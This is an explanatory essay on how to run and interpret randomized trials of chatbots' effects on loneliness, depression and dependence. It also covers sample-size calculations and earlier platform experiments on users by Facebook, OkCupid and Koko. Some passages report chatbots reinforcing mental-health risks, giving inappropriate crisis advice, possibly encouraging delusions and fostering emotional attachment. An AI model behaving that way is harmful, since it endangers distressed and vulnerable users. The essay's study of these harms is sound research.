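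The effect on loneliness is small for a trial of this size. The team planned to detect an effect of at least 0.3, three times what they found. Asking each participant about loneliness up to five times made the estimate more precise than a single survey would have, and the reported p-value implies a standard error of about 0.045. With that standard error, only estimates of about 0.09 or more would be significant. If stopping reduces loneliness by 0.05, most trials like this one would not produce a significant result, and any significant reduction would overstate the effect by at least three quarters.

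Dropout is a bigger worry because it differed between the groups. The final survey was not completed by 14 percent of the 14-day group and 26 percent of the one-day group. Pay may explain the gap, since people earned an $80 bonus for two weeks without AI and $5.71 for one day. If the people who left the one-day group were busy and had plenty of friends, those who stayed would be lonelier than the original group, and giving up AI would look better than it is.

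Dropout could explain part of the result, but probably not all of it. Suppose that 14 percent of each arm would have dropped out anyway, and that another 12 percent of the controls left because they had less to gain by staying. For the loss of that 12 percent to explain a difference of 0.10, their loneliness would have to have improved by about 0.7 standard deviations more than that of the controls who stayed. That is a large gap for people who had given up AI for a single day.

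Participants also knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness, so those who gave up AI for two weeks may have reported feeling less lonely because they wanted to believe that it had helped. If that were the whole explanation, one would expect emotional state and well-being to improve too, and they did not. However, at follow-up the 14-day group said they were still using AI much less than the controls were, but among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT usage data, the groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or time. The data may have been too noisy to reveal a real difference, or people may have cut back on other assistants rather than ChatGPT. Or they may have reported the change they thought they ought to have made, and may have done the same with loneliness.

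Finally, the main analysis differed from the one the researchers had registered in advance. They had planned to compare the groups at the final survey, adjusting for their answers at the start, but instead fitted a model to all the surveys and added demographic characteristics. Researchers who choose an analysis after seeing the data can, even without meaning to, choose one that gives a significant result. Zhao and colleagues disclose the change and report two checks. When they estimated the effect at the final survey alone, giving more weight to participants who resembled those who had dropped out, the result was similar in size and direction. Leaving out the demographic characteristics didn't alter the findings either. These checks make it unlikely that the new model created the effect.

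The Stanford trial therefore provides moderate evidence that heavy users of a general assistant would be slightly less lonely after two weeks without it. (OpenAI helped pay the participants through a research grant but had no role in the design or analysis.) The Replika trial doesn't contradict this, because it was too small to detect an effect of 0.10 and tested a different product on people who had not built their routines around it. Zhao and colleagues point out that trials that introduce people to AI will become harder to run as the number of people who don't use it shrinks.

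### Treatment, waiting lists and a book club

Some chatbots are meant to treat people who are unwell and want help. The best-known trial of one tested Therabot, which Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes as the first generative AI therapy chatbot to undergo a clinical trial. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau advertised on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

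*Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that depression scores fell by 6.13 points after four weeks with Therabot and by 2.63 points on the waiting list. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.93 and 4.22 points. People on the waiting list improved about half as much as people with Therabot. Such improvement is common, because people tend to seek treatment when they feel worst and often recover somewhat whatever they do. Without a control group, the researchers would have credited Therabot with the full 6.13-point fall at four weeks, instead of the 3.5-point difference between the groups.

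Even 3.5 points may be too generous. Write Y(bot) for a person's depression after using Therabot, Y(other) for her depression after some equally absorbing activity with just as many reminders and as much hope attached, and Y(wait) for her depression after waiting. Then

Y(bot) − Y(wait) = [Y(bot) − Y(other)] + [Y(other) − Y(wait)]

The first bracket is what Therabot itself adds. The second is the benefit of having something to do every day and expecting it to help. A comparison with a waiting list measures the two together.

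Waiting can also make people worse off than if they had never heard of the trial. Someone who expects free treatment in two months has less reason to find a therapist now. She also knows that nobody has treated her yet, which may influence how she answers questions about her mood. Both effects raise Y(wait) and make the treatment look more effective than it is. Still, a waiting list is the right comparison for a health service deciding whether to offer a chatbot to patients who would otherwise wait for a therapist without one.

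A trial with a more demanding control group found no benefit. As Gallagher reports, Norell and colleagues recruited 400 people from racial and ethnic minority groups who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. They randomly assigned each person to either Rosie, a chatbot for questions about maternal health, or a club that sent members a children's book every month and let them contact the study's staff. A year later, people with Rosie scored 0.10 points higher on an anxiety scale that runs from 0 to 21, and 0.23 points lower on a depression scale that runs from 0 to 27. Neither difference was significant. The 95 percent confidence interval for depression ran from −1.05 to +0.59, so Rosie is unlikely to have lowered depression scores by much more than a point.

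Norell's trial doesn't show that Therabot's benefit would disappear if its users were compared with a book club, because the two trials also differed in other ways. Half of Norell's participants began with a depression score of 3 or less, so they could not have improved by the 6 points that Therabot's users did. Rosie also answers health questions rather than providing therapy, and its trial lasted a year rather than eight weeks. Any of these differences could explain the different results as well as the control group does. Norell and colleagues do think the book club may have narrowed the gap.

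A pilot trial with Spanish-speaking mothers shows how much the control group matters. In *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers*, mothers who used Rosie became significantly less anxious and stressed over three months, but their improvement was not significantly greater than that of mothers in a book club. Without the book club for comparison, Rosie would have appeared to work. In *Woebot for Postpartum Mood and Anxiety*, Ajayi, Kueper and colleagues (2026) compared a therapy chatbot for new mothers with a waiting list and reported exploratory signs that it helped with stress and mood. Woebot may be the better chatbot, or it may have looked better because it was compared with a waiting list.

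The most demanding test of a chatbot is to compare it with a treatment that people could otherwise have had. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that distressed university students who used a conversational AI for 12 weeks were less anxious at the end than those who attended group therapy in person. Attention alone can't easily explain the difference, since group therapy also provides plenty of it. But Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* quotes the investigators as saying that such a system is probably best used early on or alongside other care.

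### When people ignore their assignment

Researchers can offer people a chatbot but can't make them use it. *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) recruited 1,964 Mexican women with at least mild psychological distress. It offered half of them free access to Mindsurf, an app with mood tracking, guided exercises and an AI conversational agent trained in cognitive behavioural therapy. The other half got access after six months. Of the women offered the app, 87 percent downloaded it, but only about 10 percent were still using it after six months.

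Angelucci and colleagues compared everyone who had been offered the app with everyone who had not, whether or not they used it. Comparing only the women who downloaded it with the control group would have brought back selection bias, since those women may have been more hopeful or more organized. The full comparison gives the intention-to-treat effect, which here is the effect of the offer. Over six months, the offer improved mental health by 0.29 standard deviations and reduced feelings of isolation by about 0.2. Among the Stanford participants, by contrast, giving up AI reduced loneliness. The two results are compatible because the Mexican women were in distress and received an app built to help with it, while the Americans mostly used ChatGPT to get things done.

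The Mexican control group was in effect on a six-month waiting list, so these estimates may also overstate the app's benefits. The offer of the app raised the share of women who had recently seen a therapist by about 5 percentage points, which the researchers interpret as the app making therapy easier to seek or more useful. But if the women in the control group knew that a free app was coming, some may have put off therapy to wait for it, which would also widen the gap. The researchers did test for demand effects more directly than most, by telling a random subset of participants what the study was expected to find. This did not increase the app's apparent benefits.

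Sometimes an offer is all that researchers can randomize. ChatGPT is available to anyone, so a control group can't be kept from it without a ban. In an encouragement design, researchers randomly invite some people to use a product, for instance with an email or a free subscription, and leave everyone free to do as they like. Write Z = 1 for people who get the invitation and Z = 0 for the rest, and D = 1 for people who use the product and D = 0 for those who don't. The effect of using it is then

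(E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[D | Z = 1] − E[D | Z = 0])

The numerator is the effect of the invitation on the outcome, and the denominator is its effect on use. For Mindsurf, if no one in the control group had the full app, the ratio is 0.29 / 0.87 = 0.33 standard deviations. Angelucci and colleagues did the same kind of calculation and also found that the effect of downloading the app was close to the effect of being offered it.

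To see why the division works, suppose a university invites a random half of its students to use a chatbot and later measures every student's loneliness on a scale from 0 to 10. The students fall into three groups, though no one can tell who belongs to which.

| Students who | Share | Loneliness if not invited | Loneliness if invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| use the chatbot anyway | 20% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
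| use it only if invited | 40% | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| never use it | 40% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Everyone | 100% | 5.0 | 4.8 |

The invitation lowers average loneliness by 0.2 points and raises chatbot use from 20 to 60 percent. The whole drop must come from the 40 percent of students who use the chatbot only if invited, because the invitation doesn't change anyone else's behaviour. Dividing 0.2 by 0.4 shows that the chatbot lowers these students' loneliness by an average of 0.5 points. Economists call this a local average treatment effect.

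The calculation requires random invitations and enough people responding to them. It also assumes that the invitation affects loneliness only by changing who uses the chatbot. A friendly email from the university might itself cheer students up, and the division would magnify the error. If the email lowered loneliness by 0.05 points, the estimate would be off by 0.05 / 0.4, or about 0.13 points. There must also be no students who would use the chatbot without an invitation but refuse it with one. As in any trial, one student's invitation must not affect another's loneliness, which is doubtful if they share a room.

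Researchers also have to define "use" sensibly. After six months, the offer of Mindsurf still improved mental health by 0.25 standard deviations, though only a tenth of the women were using it. Dividing by that tenth would give an absurd effect of 2.5, because it would attribute the entire benefit to the women still using the app. Angelucci and colleagues found that many women kept up the habits the app had taught them after they stopped using it. The Stanford trial has a milder version of this problem. Counting only the 81 percent who abstained for the full 14 days as compliant raises the effect on loneliness from 0.10 to about 0.12, but ignores any benefit to people who slipped once and otherwise kept to the ban.

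Encouragement designs need many participants, because the division magnifies random error as well. If an invitation raises use by 40 percentage points, a trial needs about six times as many people as one in which everyone does as assigned. Encouragement designs also can't measure effects on people whose use doesn't change with the invitation. If someone would talk to a companion chatbot every night with or without an email from the university, the estimate doesn't reflect how much the chatbot helps or harms them.

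## Which outcomes should be measured, and how many participants does that take?

The size of a trial depends on what its researchers want to detect. A few hundred participants are enough to show that users like one chatbot better than another. It takes thousands to show that a chatbot makes users slightly lonelier, and hundreds of thousands to show that it makes a few of them suicidal.

### Questionnaires and daily reports

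Most trials rely on short questionnaires that psychologists developed long before the current chatbots. Kirk and colleagues, who compared warm and cold chatbots, gave participants four of these questionnaires, totaling 23 questions, before and after a month of conversations.

| Scale | Measures | Sample item | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-4 (4 items) | Depression and anxiety | "Feeling down, depressed, or hopeless" | 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day); total 0–12 |
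| WHO-5 (5 items) | Well-being | "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits" | 0 (at no time) to 5 (all of the time); total times 4, so 0–100 |
| UCLA-8 (8 items) | Loneliness | "I lack companionship" | 1 (never) to 4 (always); total 8–32 |
| Lubben-6 (6 items) | Social ties | "How many relatives do you see or hear from at least once a month?" | 0 (none) to 5 (nine or more); total 0–30 |

PHQ-4 and WHO-5 cover the past two weeks, so if participants fill them in only at the start and end of a month, they will miss a terrible first week. PHQ-4 also has no question about suicide. Lubben-6 counts people in broad bands, so a woman who goes from ringing her sister every evening to ringing her once a month gets the same score, even though this is the kind of change that worries people about chatbots.

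The UCLA-8 loneliness scale comes closer to measuring how people feel about the company they have, but low mood can affect the answers too. Kirk and colleagues ran a factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer alike, and it grouped some of the loneliness questions with those on depression and well-being rather than those on social ties. They therefore combined all 23 questions into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health.

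Researchers have no comparably well-tested scale for dependence on a chatbot. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) examined 119 articles and found that most dependence scales were either adapted from smartphone or internet addiction questionnaires or created by the researchers themselves. Nobody had checked them against clinical assessments, and some didn't distinguish needing a chatbot for work from needing it for company. One study in the review classified 76 percent of 1,000 users as lightly to moderately dependent, but that figure means little until someone shows that people with high scores are worse off.

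To measure attachment, Kirk and colleagues had participants rate one statement each week: "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Average sadness rose over the month, but mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. The ratings therefore partly measured how people felt about the end of the study.

Daily reports rely less on memory and can show when a change happens. Zhao and colleagues had participants give up AI for either two weeks or one day, and sent them short surveys on most days. The two-week group reported 0.15 standard deviations more social interactions per day than the one-day group, and the gap widened over the fortnight, which surveys at only the start and end would have missed. But daily surveys take up participants' time, and some may skip them on their worst days. Asking people every evening about their social lives may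 also prompt them to call someone, though this affects both groups.

### What people do and what they type

People can misjudge or misreport their feelings, so some researchers also record behaviour. At the end of the British trial, Kirk and colleagues told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to their chatbot or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so participants weren't paid for the extra time a goodbye took, but 44 percent still said goodbye. Those who did averaged 66 out of 100 on the weekly sadness question, compared with 36 for those who finished immediately.

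The goodbye task is still an imperfect measure of attachment, because people are often polite to machines. Participants with the coldest chatbot also said goodbye unusually often, and 16 percent of those who did felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 percent at the other doses. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session, which suggests that politeness isn't the only reason, but people weren't randomly assigned to a month or a session. Saying a brief goodbye is also very different from grieving. Diel and colleagues describe interviews with 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down, who compared their loss to the death of a loved one.

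Akbulut and colleagues used a behavioural test of over-reliance. Participants had to suggest unusual uses for a household item with help from a chatbot, and some of the chatbot's ideas were impossible. Participants believed that their bonus depended partly on giving plausible answers, so accepting a bad idea seemed to cost them money. The test shows whether people check a chatbot's suggestions when a little money is at stake, but not whether they would follow its advice on a major decision such as leaving a husband.

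Researchers can also score every conversation with classifiers like those OpenAI ran on ChatGPT, which takes none of the participants' time. But people without a chatbot have no conversations to score, so this method cannot compare users with non-users. Even a comparison between two chatbots can be ambiguous. If people mention suicide more often to a warm chatbot than to a cold one, the warm one may have made them feel worse, or it may only have made them more willing to talk.

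Some researchers test chatbots on simulated users. Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* describes a test of nine chatbots in 810 conversations with simulated users who had vulnerabilities such as depression or psychosis. Such audits are a good way to find dangerous replies before anyone gets hurt, but they can't show how a real person would react to one.

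### The other person in the relationship

The trials of warmth, flattery and abstinence measured relationships by asking only the chatbot users. A man who finds his evenings with a chatbot soothing may report that his marriage is fine, while his wife would say that he has stopped talking to her. Akbulut and colleagues note that researchers have hardly examined how personalised chatbots affect users' relationships.

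Researchers could ask each participant to name a partner or close friend, and then ask that person how often the two of them talked and how well the participant listened. If the partner or friend doesn't know which group the participant is in, hopes and fears about chatbots will have less influence on the answers. Participants should name the person before random assignment, because otherwise the chatbot could affect whom they choose. However, the loneliest participants may have nobody to name, and a partner or friend can report only what the participant lets them see. The partner or friend also has to consent, and may not answer honestly unless the participant will never see the answers.

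A chatbot can also affect the partner's own well-being. This is spillover, and it breaks the assumption that one person's assignment doesn't influence another person's outcome. Suppose both members of many couples join a trial. A chatbot makes its user 1 point less lonely, but it takes up so much attention that the user's partner becomes 1 point lonelier. Each person's loneliness then depends on both assignments:

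| | Partner has no chatbot | Partner has a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Person has no chatbot | 5 | 6 |
| Person has a chatbot | 4 | 5 |

Suppose everyone in a group of couples has a loneliness score of 5, and a chatbot lowers its user's score by 1 point but raises their partner's by 1. If everyone had a chatbot, the average would still be 5. But a trial that gives a chatbot to one randomly chosen member of each couple compares an average of 4 with an average of 6, so the chatbot appears to reduce loneliness by 2 points. If the researchers instead flip a coin for each person, half the people in each group have a partner with a chatbot, so the averages are 4.5 and 5.5 and the apparent benefit is 1 point. To find out what happens when everyone has a chatbot, the researchers must give it to both members of a couple or to neither. If they also include couples in which only one member gets it, they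 can estimate the effects on the user and the partner separately.

Spillover can hide an effect too. If people who give up AI start phoning friends in the control group, the friends may become less lonely as well, which narrows the difference between the groups.

Randomizing couples or larger groups requires more participants, because people in the same group resemble each other and so provide less information than strangers would. The number needed grows by a factor of

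1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two people in the same group. For couples with a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.3. For student halls with 50 residents each, a correlation of only 0.05 raises it to 3.45.

### The sample-size formula

Researchers usually plan for a statistical power of 80 percent, meaning that if an effect of a given size exists, the trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting it. With n people in each arm, the standard error of the difference between the arms, in standard deviations, is √(2/n). A result is significant at the 5 percent level if the difference is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To clear that bar 80 percent of the time, the true effect d has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. So

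d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

and solving for n gives

n ≈ 15.7 / d²

Because d is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of participants.

| True effect (d) | People per arm | People per arm with a good baseline measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 175 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 800 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 3,200 |

Almost no one would notice an effect of 0.05 standard deviations on themselves, but it can matter for a product with a vast number of users. Suppose loneliness follows a bell curve and 2.5 percent of users are above a cut-off for being very lonely. If a chatbot makes everyone 0.05 standard deviations lonelier, that share rises to 2.8 percent. Among 100 million users, that is about 300,000 more very lonely people.

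The easiest way to reduce the number of participants needed is to measure the outcome before the trial as well, as in the last column of the table. Much of the variation in loneliness at the end of a trial comes from differences that existed at the start, and researchers can remove that part by adjusting for each person's first score. If the two scores have a correlation of r, the share of the variance that remains is 1 − r². For r = 0.7 this is 0.51, so the trial needs only 51 percent as many people as it would without the adjustment. Subtracting the first score from the second works less well. It leaves 2(1 − r) of the variance, which is 60 percent for r = 0.7, and if r is below 0.5, it adds more noise than it removes.

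Baseline adjustment probably explains most of the British trial's precision. With about 800 people each for the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding chatbots, an unadjusted comparison would have had a margin of error of about 0.10 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues reported a margin of 0.05 for emotional health.

Measuring the outcome several times further reduces the number of participants needed. With one survey before the trial and four during it, and a correlation of 0.7 between any two surveys, a trial needs about 29 percent as many participants as it would with only one survey, at the end. But the trial then measures the average effect over the period, so an effect that appears only at the end would be diluted.

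### Dropout, several outcomes and small groups

If 20 percent of participants will drop out, researchers need to recruit 1,570 / 0.8, or about 1,960 people per arm, to end up with 1,570. Recruiting more people doesn't correct the bias that arises if different kinds of people leave each arm. Kirk and colleagues paid bonuses for completed weeks and allowed one missed session a week, which kept 91 percent of the people who had started talking to their chatbot in the trial until the final session. Dropout did not differ between arms. In Zhao's trial, 24 percent of the two-week group and 34 percent of the one-day group were missing from the follow-up survey, so the reduction in loneliness reported in that survey is less certain than the one during the trial.

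Measuring more outcomes makes a false positive more likely. If a chatbot has no effect on any of ten unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one of them looks significant at the 5 percent level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent by the number of tests. With ten outcomes, each must be significant at the 0.5 percent level, and the formula becomes n ≈ 26.6/d². Detecting an effect of 0.1 then takes about 2,660 people per arm instead of 1,570.

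The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It aims to limit the expected share of false alarms among the results that researchers declare significant. They rank their m p-values from smallest to largest and compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the second with 2 × 0.05/m, and so on. They find the largest p-value that is below its threshold, and declare that result and all those ranked before it significant. Akbulut and colleagues planned for this correction by simulating their trial 5,000 times. For an effect of 0.3, the basic formula gives 175 people per arm, and raising the power to 90 percent brings it to 234. They needed 380, mostly because of the correction.

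Researchers can avoid much of the correction for multiple comparisons by naming one or two main outcomes in advance. Zhao and colleagues left their p-value of 0.028 for loneliness unadjusted because they had registered it as a separate hypothesis. That is legitimate, but a Bonferroni correction for their three primary outcomes would have raised the p-value to 0.084, which is not significant.

Effects on vulnerable people are harder to detect, because a trial of the general public includes so few of them. Four percent of the British participants used AI every day for company or emotional support. Suppose a chatbot made such people lonelier by 0.5 standard deviations, a large effect, and had no effect on anyone else. The average effect would be 0.02 standard deviations, and detecting it would take about 39,000 people per arm. A trial that recruited only these daily users would need 63 per arm.

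Researchers could also name daily companion users as a subgroup in advance and look for the effect among them within a general trial. With 1,575 people per arm, the trial would include about 63 of these users per arm, enough to detect a harm of 0.5. If the harm were 0.1, the trial would again need about 39,000 people per arm. Recruiting vulnerable people directly would take far fewer participants, but it means deliberately exposing the people most likely to be hurt.

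### Rare and severe outcomes

The outcomes that worry people most are too rare for any of the trials described so far to detect reliably. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in their conversations, 0.15 percent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These groups overlap. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculates that with about 800 million weekly users, 0.15 percent is 1.2 million people. More recent OpenAI figures, in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), cover how long teenagers use ChatGPT, not how many people are in danger.

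Suppose a new version of ChatGPT raised the share with signs of suicidal planning from 0.15 to 0.18 percent. Among 800 million users, that would be 240,000 more people every week. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the number of people needed per arm is

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares in the two arms. With 0.0015 and 0.0018, this gives

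7.85 × (0.001498 + 0.001797) / 0.0003² ≈ 287,000

The two arms together would need 574,000 people, 46 times the French trial's 12,365 adults. The result would depend on about 86 people, the difference between the 431 cases expected in one arm and the 517 expected in the other.

A longer trial would need fewer people. If different users showed these signs each week, about 0.6 percent would do so at some point in four weeks, and detecting the same proportional rise would take about 71,000 people per arm. But many users probably show them in more than one week, so the number needed is between 71,000 per arm and the number for a one-week trial.

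Classifier errors push the number of participants needed back up. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. If a classifier catches 90 percent of real cases and wrongly flags one in 1,000 other people, about 43 percent of the people it flags are false alarms, because real cases are so rare. The trial would then need about 535,000 people per arm instead of 287,000. OpenAI also warns that its future estimates may not be comparable with past ones. A trial can avoid this problem by scoring both arms with the same classifier, but year-to-year comparisons cannot.

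Dropout is also a much bigger problem when the result depends on 86 people. If 1 percent of an arm stopped using ChatGPT, the data would lose 2,870 people. A version that drove distressed users away would look safer, because people who have left have no conversations to classify.

Measuring signs of suicide planning does not measure suicide attempts or deaths. Roughly nine in 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, a trial would need about 4.8 million people per arm, followed for a year, to detect a 20 percent increase in deaths. Researchers would also have to link participants' chatbot accounts to death records.

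Only a provider can run trials on this scale. Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, reported that ChatGPT had more than a billion monthly users, so OpenAI could fill both arms of the suicide trial overnight by running an A/B test on fewer than one in a thousand of them. But those users wouldn't know they were in a trial of whether a product makes people more suicidal, and OpenAI would be running a classifier on the private conversations of all 574,000 to find about 950 cases. If OpenAI asked for consent first, many people would decline or never answer, and those who agreed might differ from the users it most needs to learn about.

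A university would need fewer participants if it recruited people at high risk. If 5 percent of them would show signs of suicidal planning during the trial, detecting a rise to 6 percent would take about 8,200 people per arm. A large collaboration could recruit that many, but every participant would be someone a bad chatbot could seriously harm.

### Harms that nobody has measured

The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*, an account of a panel discussion, concludes that chatbots are probably harming people but that nobody can measure how much. Diel and colleagues reached a similar view of the research. Of the 29 empirical articles they found on using chatbots for mental health support, 18 tested how chatbots responded to scripted prompts. These tests show that chatbots can give inappropriate advice in a crisis, but not how often they do so in ordinary use or whether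 people follow the advice.

A randomized trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI measured loneliness and dependence. Diel and colleagues describe this trial in their review, yet they write that randomized trials of harm are often ethically infeasible and that they found none. Deactivation trials can also test for harm without exposing anyone to more of it.

There is even less evidence on psychosis. Six of the seven articles in the review were conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots on simulated users. Diel and colleagues recommend studying the chat histories of people who have had delusional episodes. These could show whether a chatbot encouraged a delusion, but not whether the person would have become ill without the chatbot. A randomized trial would need about 616,000 people per arm to detect a 20 percent rise in the signs of psychosis or mania that OpenAI counts.

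## What went wrong in earlier experiments on platform users?

In 2012, Facebook altered what 689,003 of its users saw, without telling them, to find out whether emotions spread online. The dating site OkCupid, the peer-support service Koko and researchers at the University of Zurich have run smaller experiments without asking people to join a study. All four caused outrage when the public learned of them. Facebook's owner, Meta, was later accused of stopping a study and withholding the results because they made the company look bad.

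### Facebook and its users' emotions

Facebook had a reason to study how posts affect its users' emotions. In *Research at Facebook*, Schroepfer (2014) recalled that studies from 2011 had suggested that friends' cheerful posts made people feel bad. In *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) tested whether people instead pick up the emotions they read. The experiment ran for a week in January 2012 and changed the News Feed, the selection of friends' posts that Facebook shows each user.

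Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. In one experiment Facebook hid some positive posts, and in the other it hid some negative ones. Each time a user opened the feed, each targeted post had a 10 to 90 percent chance of being hidden, depending on the user's ID number. A hidden post could still appear in the feed later, and it stayed on the friend's own page. Each experiment had its own control group, for whom Facebook hid a similar number of posts at random. The control groups had to differ because 46.8 percent of posts contained positive words and only 22.4 percent contained negative ones, so hiding a tenth of the positive posts removed about twice as much of the feed as hiding a tenth of the negative ones.

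People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words in their own updates, by 0.1 percentage points (d = 0.02), and slightly more negative ones, by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts had the reverse effects, of 0.07 and 0.06 points. A difference of 0.1 percentage points is one word in a thousand. Participants who posted wrote about 200 words each that week, so an average user would have needed five weeks to write one positive word fewer. (Kramer and colleagues give d = 0.001 for their smallest effect, but the test statistic they report implies about 0.01, so the published figure is probably a misprint.)

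These are effects on what people typed. Someone who sees a gloomier feed may write less cheerfully to fit in, without feeling any worse. If the words did reflect feelings, the average harm was tiny. But the researchers did not report checking whether anyone came to serious harm, and an average over hundreds of thousands of people would not reveal it.

Critics objected mainly to the lack of consent and of independent review, according to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*. Kramer and colleagues wrote that users gave informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened an account. EPIC, a privacy group that complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about the study, points out in *In re: Facebook* that the policy in force at the time did not mention research. Facebook added the word in May 2012, four months after the experiment. The company replied that users had consented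 whether or not the policy used the word, as Vincent (2014) reported in *Facebook added 'research' clause to user agreement 4 months after experiments began*. But adding the word would not have fixed the problem, because a user who accepts a general policy learns nothing about the purpose or risks of a particular experiment and can't refuse it without giving up Facebook.

No ethics board reviewed the experiment, though the journal's editor believed one had. The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014) collects the conflicting accounts. Cornell University, where Hancock was a professor and Guillory a doctoral student, said its board had found nothing to review, because Facebook had run the experiment itself and Hancock had seen only the results. Susan Fiske, who edited the paper, said the authors had indicated that Cornell's board had approved the study, and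 that the journal should not second-guess a board. Cornell described its researchers' early involvement as "initial discussions", but the paper credits all three authors with designing the research. If the Cornell researchers helped design it, a board could have asked what they planned to do to people, regardless of who handled the data.

The journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, left the paper in place but published a warning. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma accepted that the US rules on human research did not bind Facebook, a private company, but was concerned that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out, which the journal expected its authors to follow.

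Facebook changed its procedures that autumn. Schroepfer, then its chief technology officer, conceded that the company should have considered non-experimental methods, sought wider and more senior review, and explained the study better. A panel of Facebook's own senior researchers, engineers, lawyers, and privacy and policy staff would now review research on deeply personal matters such as emotions. Schroepfer did not promise to ask users for consent or to put outsiders on the panel. A writer for the Petrie-Flom Center (2014), Harvard's health law center, asked whether the panel's members had any training in research ethics and whether scientists could appeal its decisions.

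### False matches on OkCupid

In July 2014, while Facebook was still being criticized, Rudder (2014), one of OkCupid's founders, defended such experiments in *We Experiment On Human Beings!* by describing his own. OkCupid gave each pair of users a match percentage based on their answers to questions. To test whether the percentage worked only because people believed it, the site told pairs with a true score of 30 percent that they were a 90 percent match. It also told some good matches that they were bad ones.

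People believed the match scores to some extent. Malysz (2016), in *OKCupid*, reports that when poor matches saw their true score of 30 percent, users sent a first message 14.2 percent of the time, and about 10 percent of those messages grew into exchanges of at least four messages. When they saw a false score of 90 percent, the figures were 16.9 and 17 percent. Rudder concluded that the suggestion made people like each other, but four messages are weak evidence of that, because a user who trusts the site may keep writing to a dull match in the hope that the conversation will improve.

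Nobody outside OkCupid approved the test. In WNYC Studios' *An Imperfect Match*, Rudder said the company had not considered asking users first, because people who know what a study is about behave differently. He also said he had not thought of consulting an ethicist, after joking about paying someone a fortune to wring his hands. OkCupid did tell users their correct scores afterwards. About 500 people had sent messages, and Rudder thought the worst possible outcome was a stale conversation.

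Rudder's interviewers objected that OkCupid had lied to people about the thing they relied on it for. One of the questions used to calculate the score asked whether anyone is ever obliged to have sex. A falsely high score could lead a woman to meet a man whose answer should have warned her off. Rudder replied that it was one question among thousands and that the site made no claims about safety. But a user who relies on the score instead of reading each answer could be misled about something that matters to her.

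OkCupid could have answered most of its question without lying. It could have shown the true score to a random half of pairs and no score to the rest. If good matches talked more than bad ones without seeing a score, the algorithm would have been detecting something real. If good matches talked more when they saw their score than when they didn't, telling them they were a good match would have helped too. Only testing the effect of a high score on a bad match requires a false score. For that, one of the interviewers suggested emailing 500 users to ask whether they would join an experiment that OkCupid couldn't describe in advance, and explaining it afterwards.

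### Machine-written sympathy on Koko

Koko lets people describe a problem and receive encouragement from other users. New Scientist's *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023) reported that most of the two million people who had used its services were adolescents. In late 2022, Koko let helpers ask OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to draft their replies, which they could edit, send or reject. According to Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023), about 4,000 people received some 30,000 messages written with this help.

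Koko's co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that users had rated these messages significantly higher than those written by people alone, and that response times had halved. But he described no random assignment. Helpers may have used the bot for easier problems if they chose when to use it, and they could discard its worst drafts before anyone rated them. The experiment therefore provided little evidence about how GPT-3 affects people in distress, even though Koko had tried it on thousands of them.

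Morris added that the messages stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped to write them, and many readers concluded that Koko had deceived its users. He later said that by "people" he had meant himself and his team. He also said that every message carried a note saying the helper wrote it with Koko Bot, and that users were told about the bot when they joined. If so, Koko disclosed far more than Facebook or OkCupid did. But it also promised to connect users with "real people who truly get you", and a distressed teenager could easily have taken the note to mean that a person did most of the writing.

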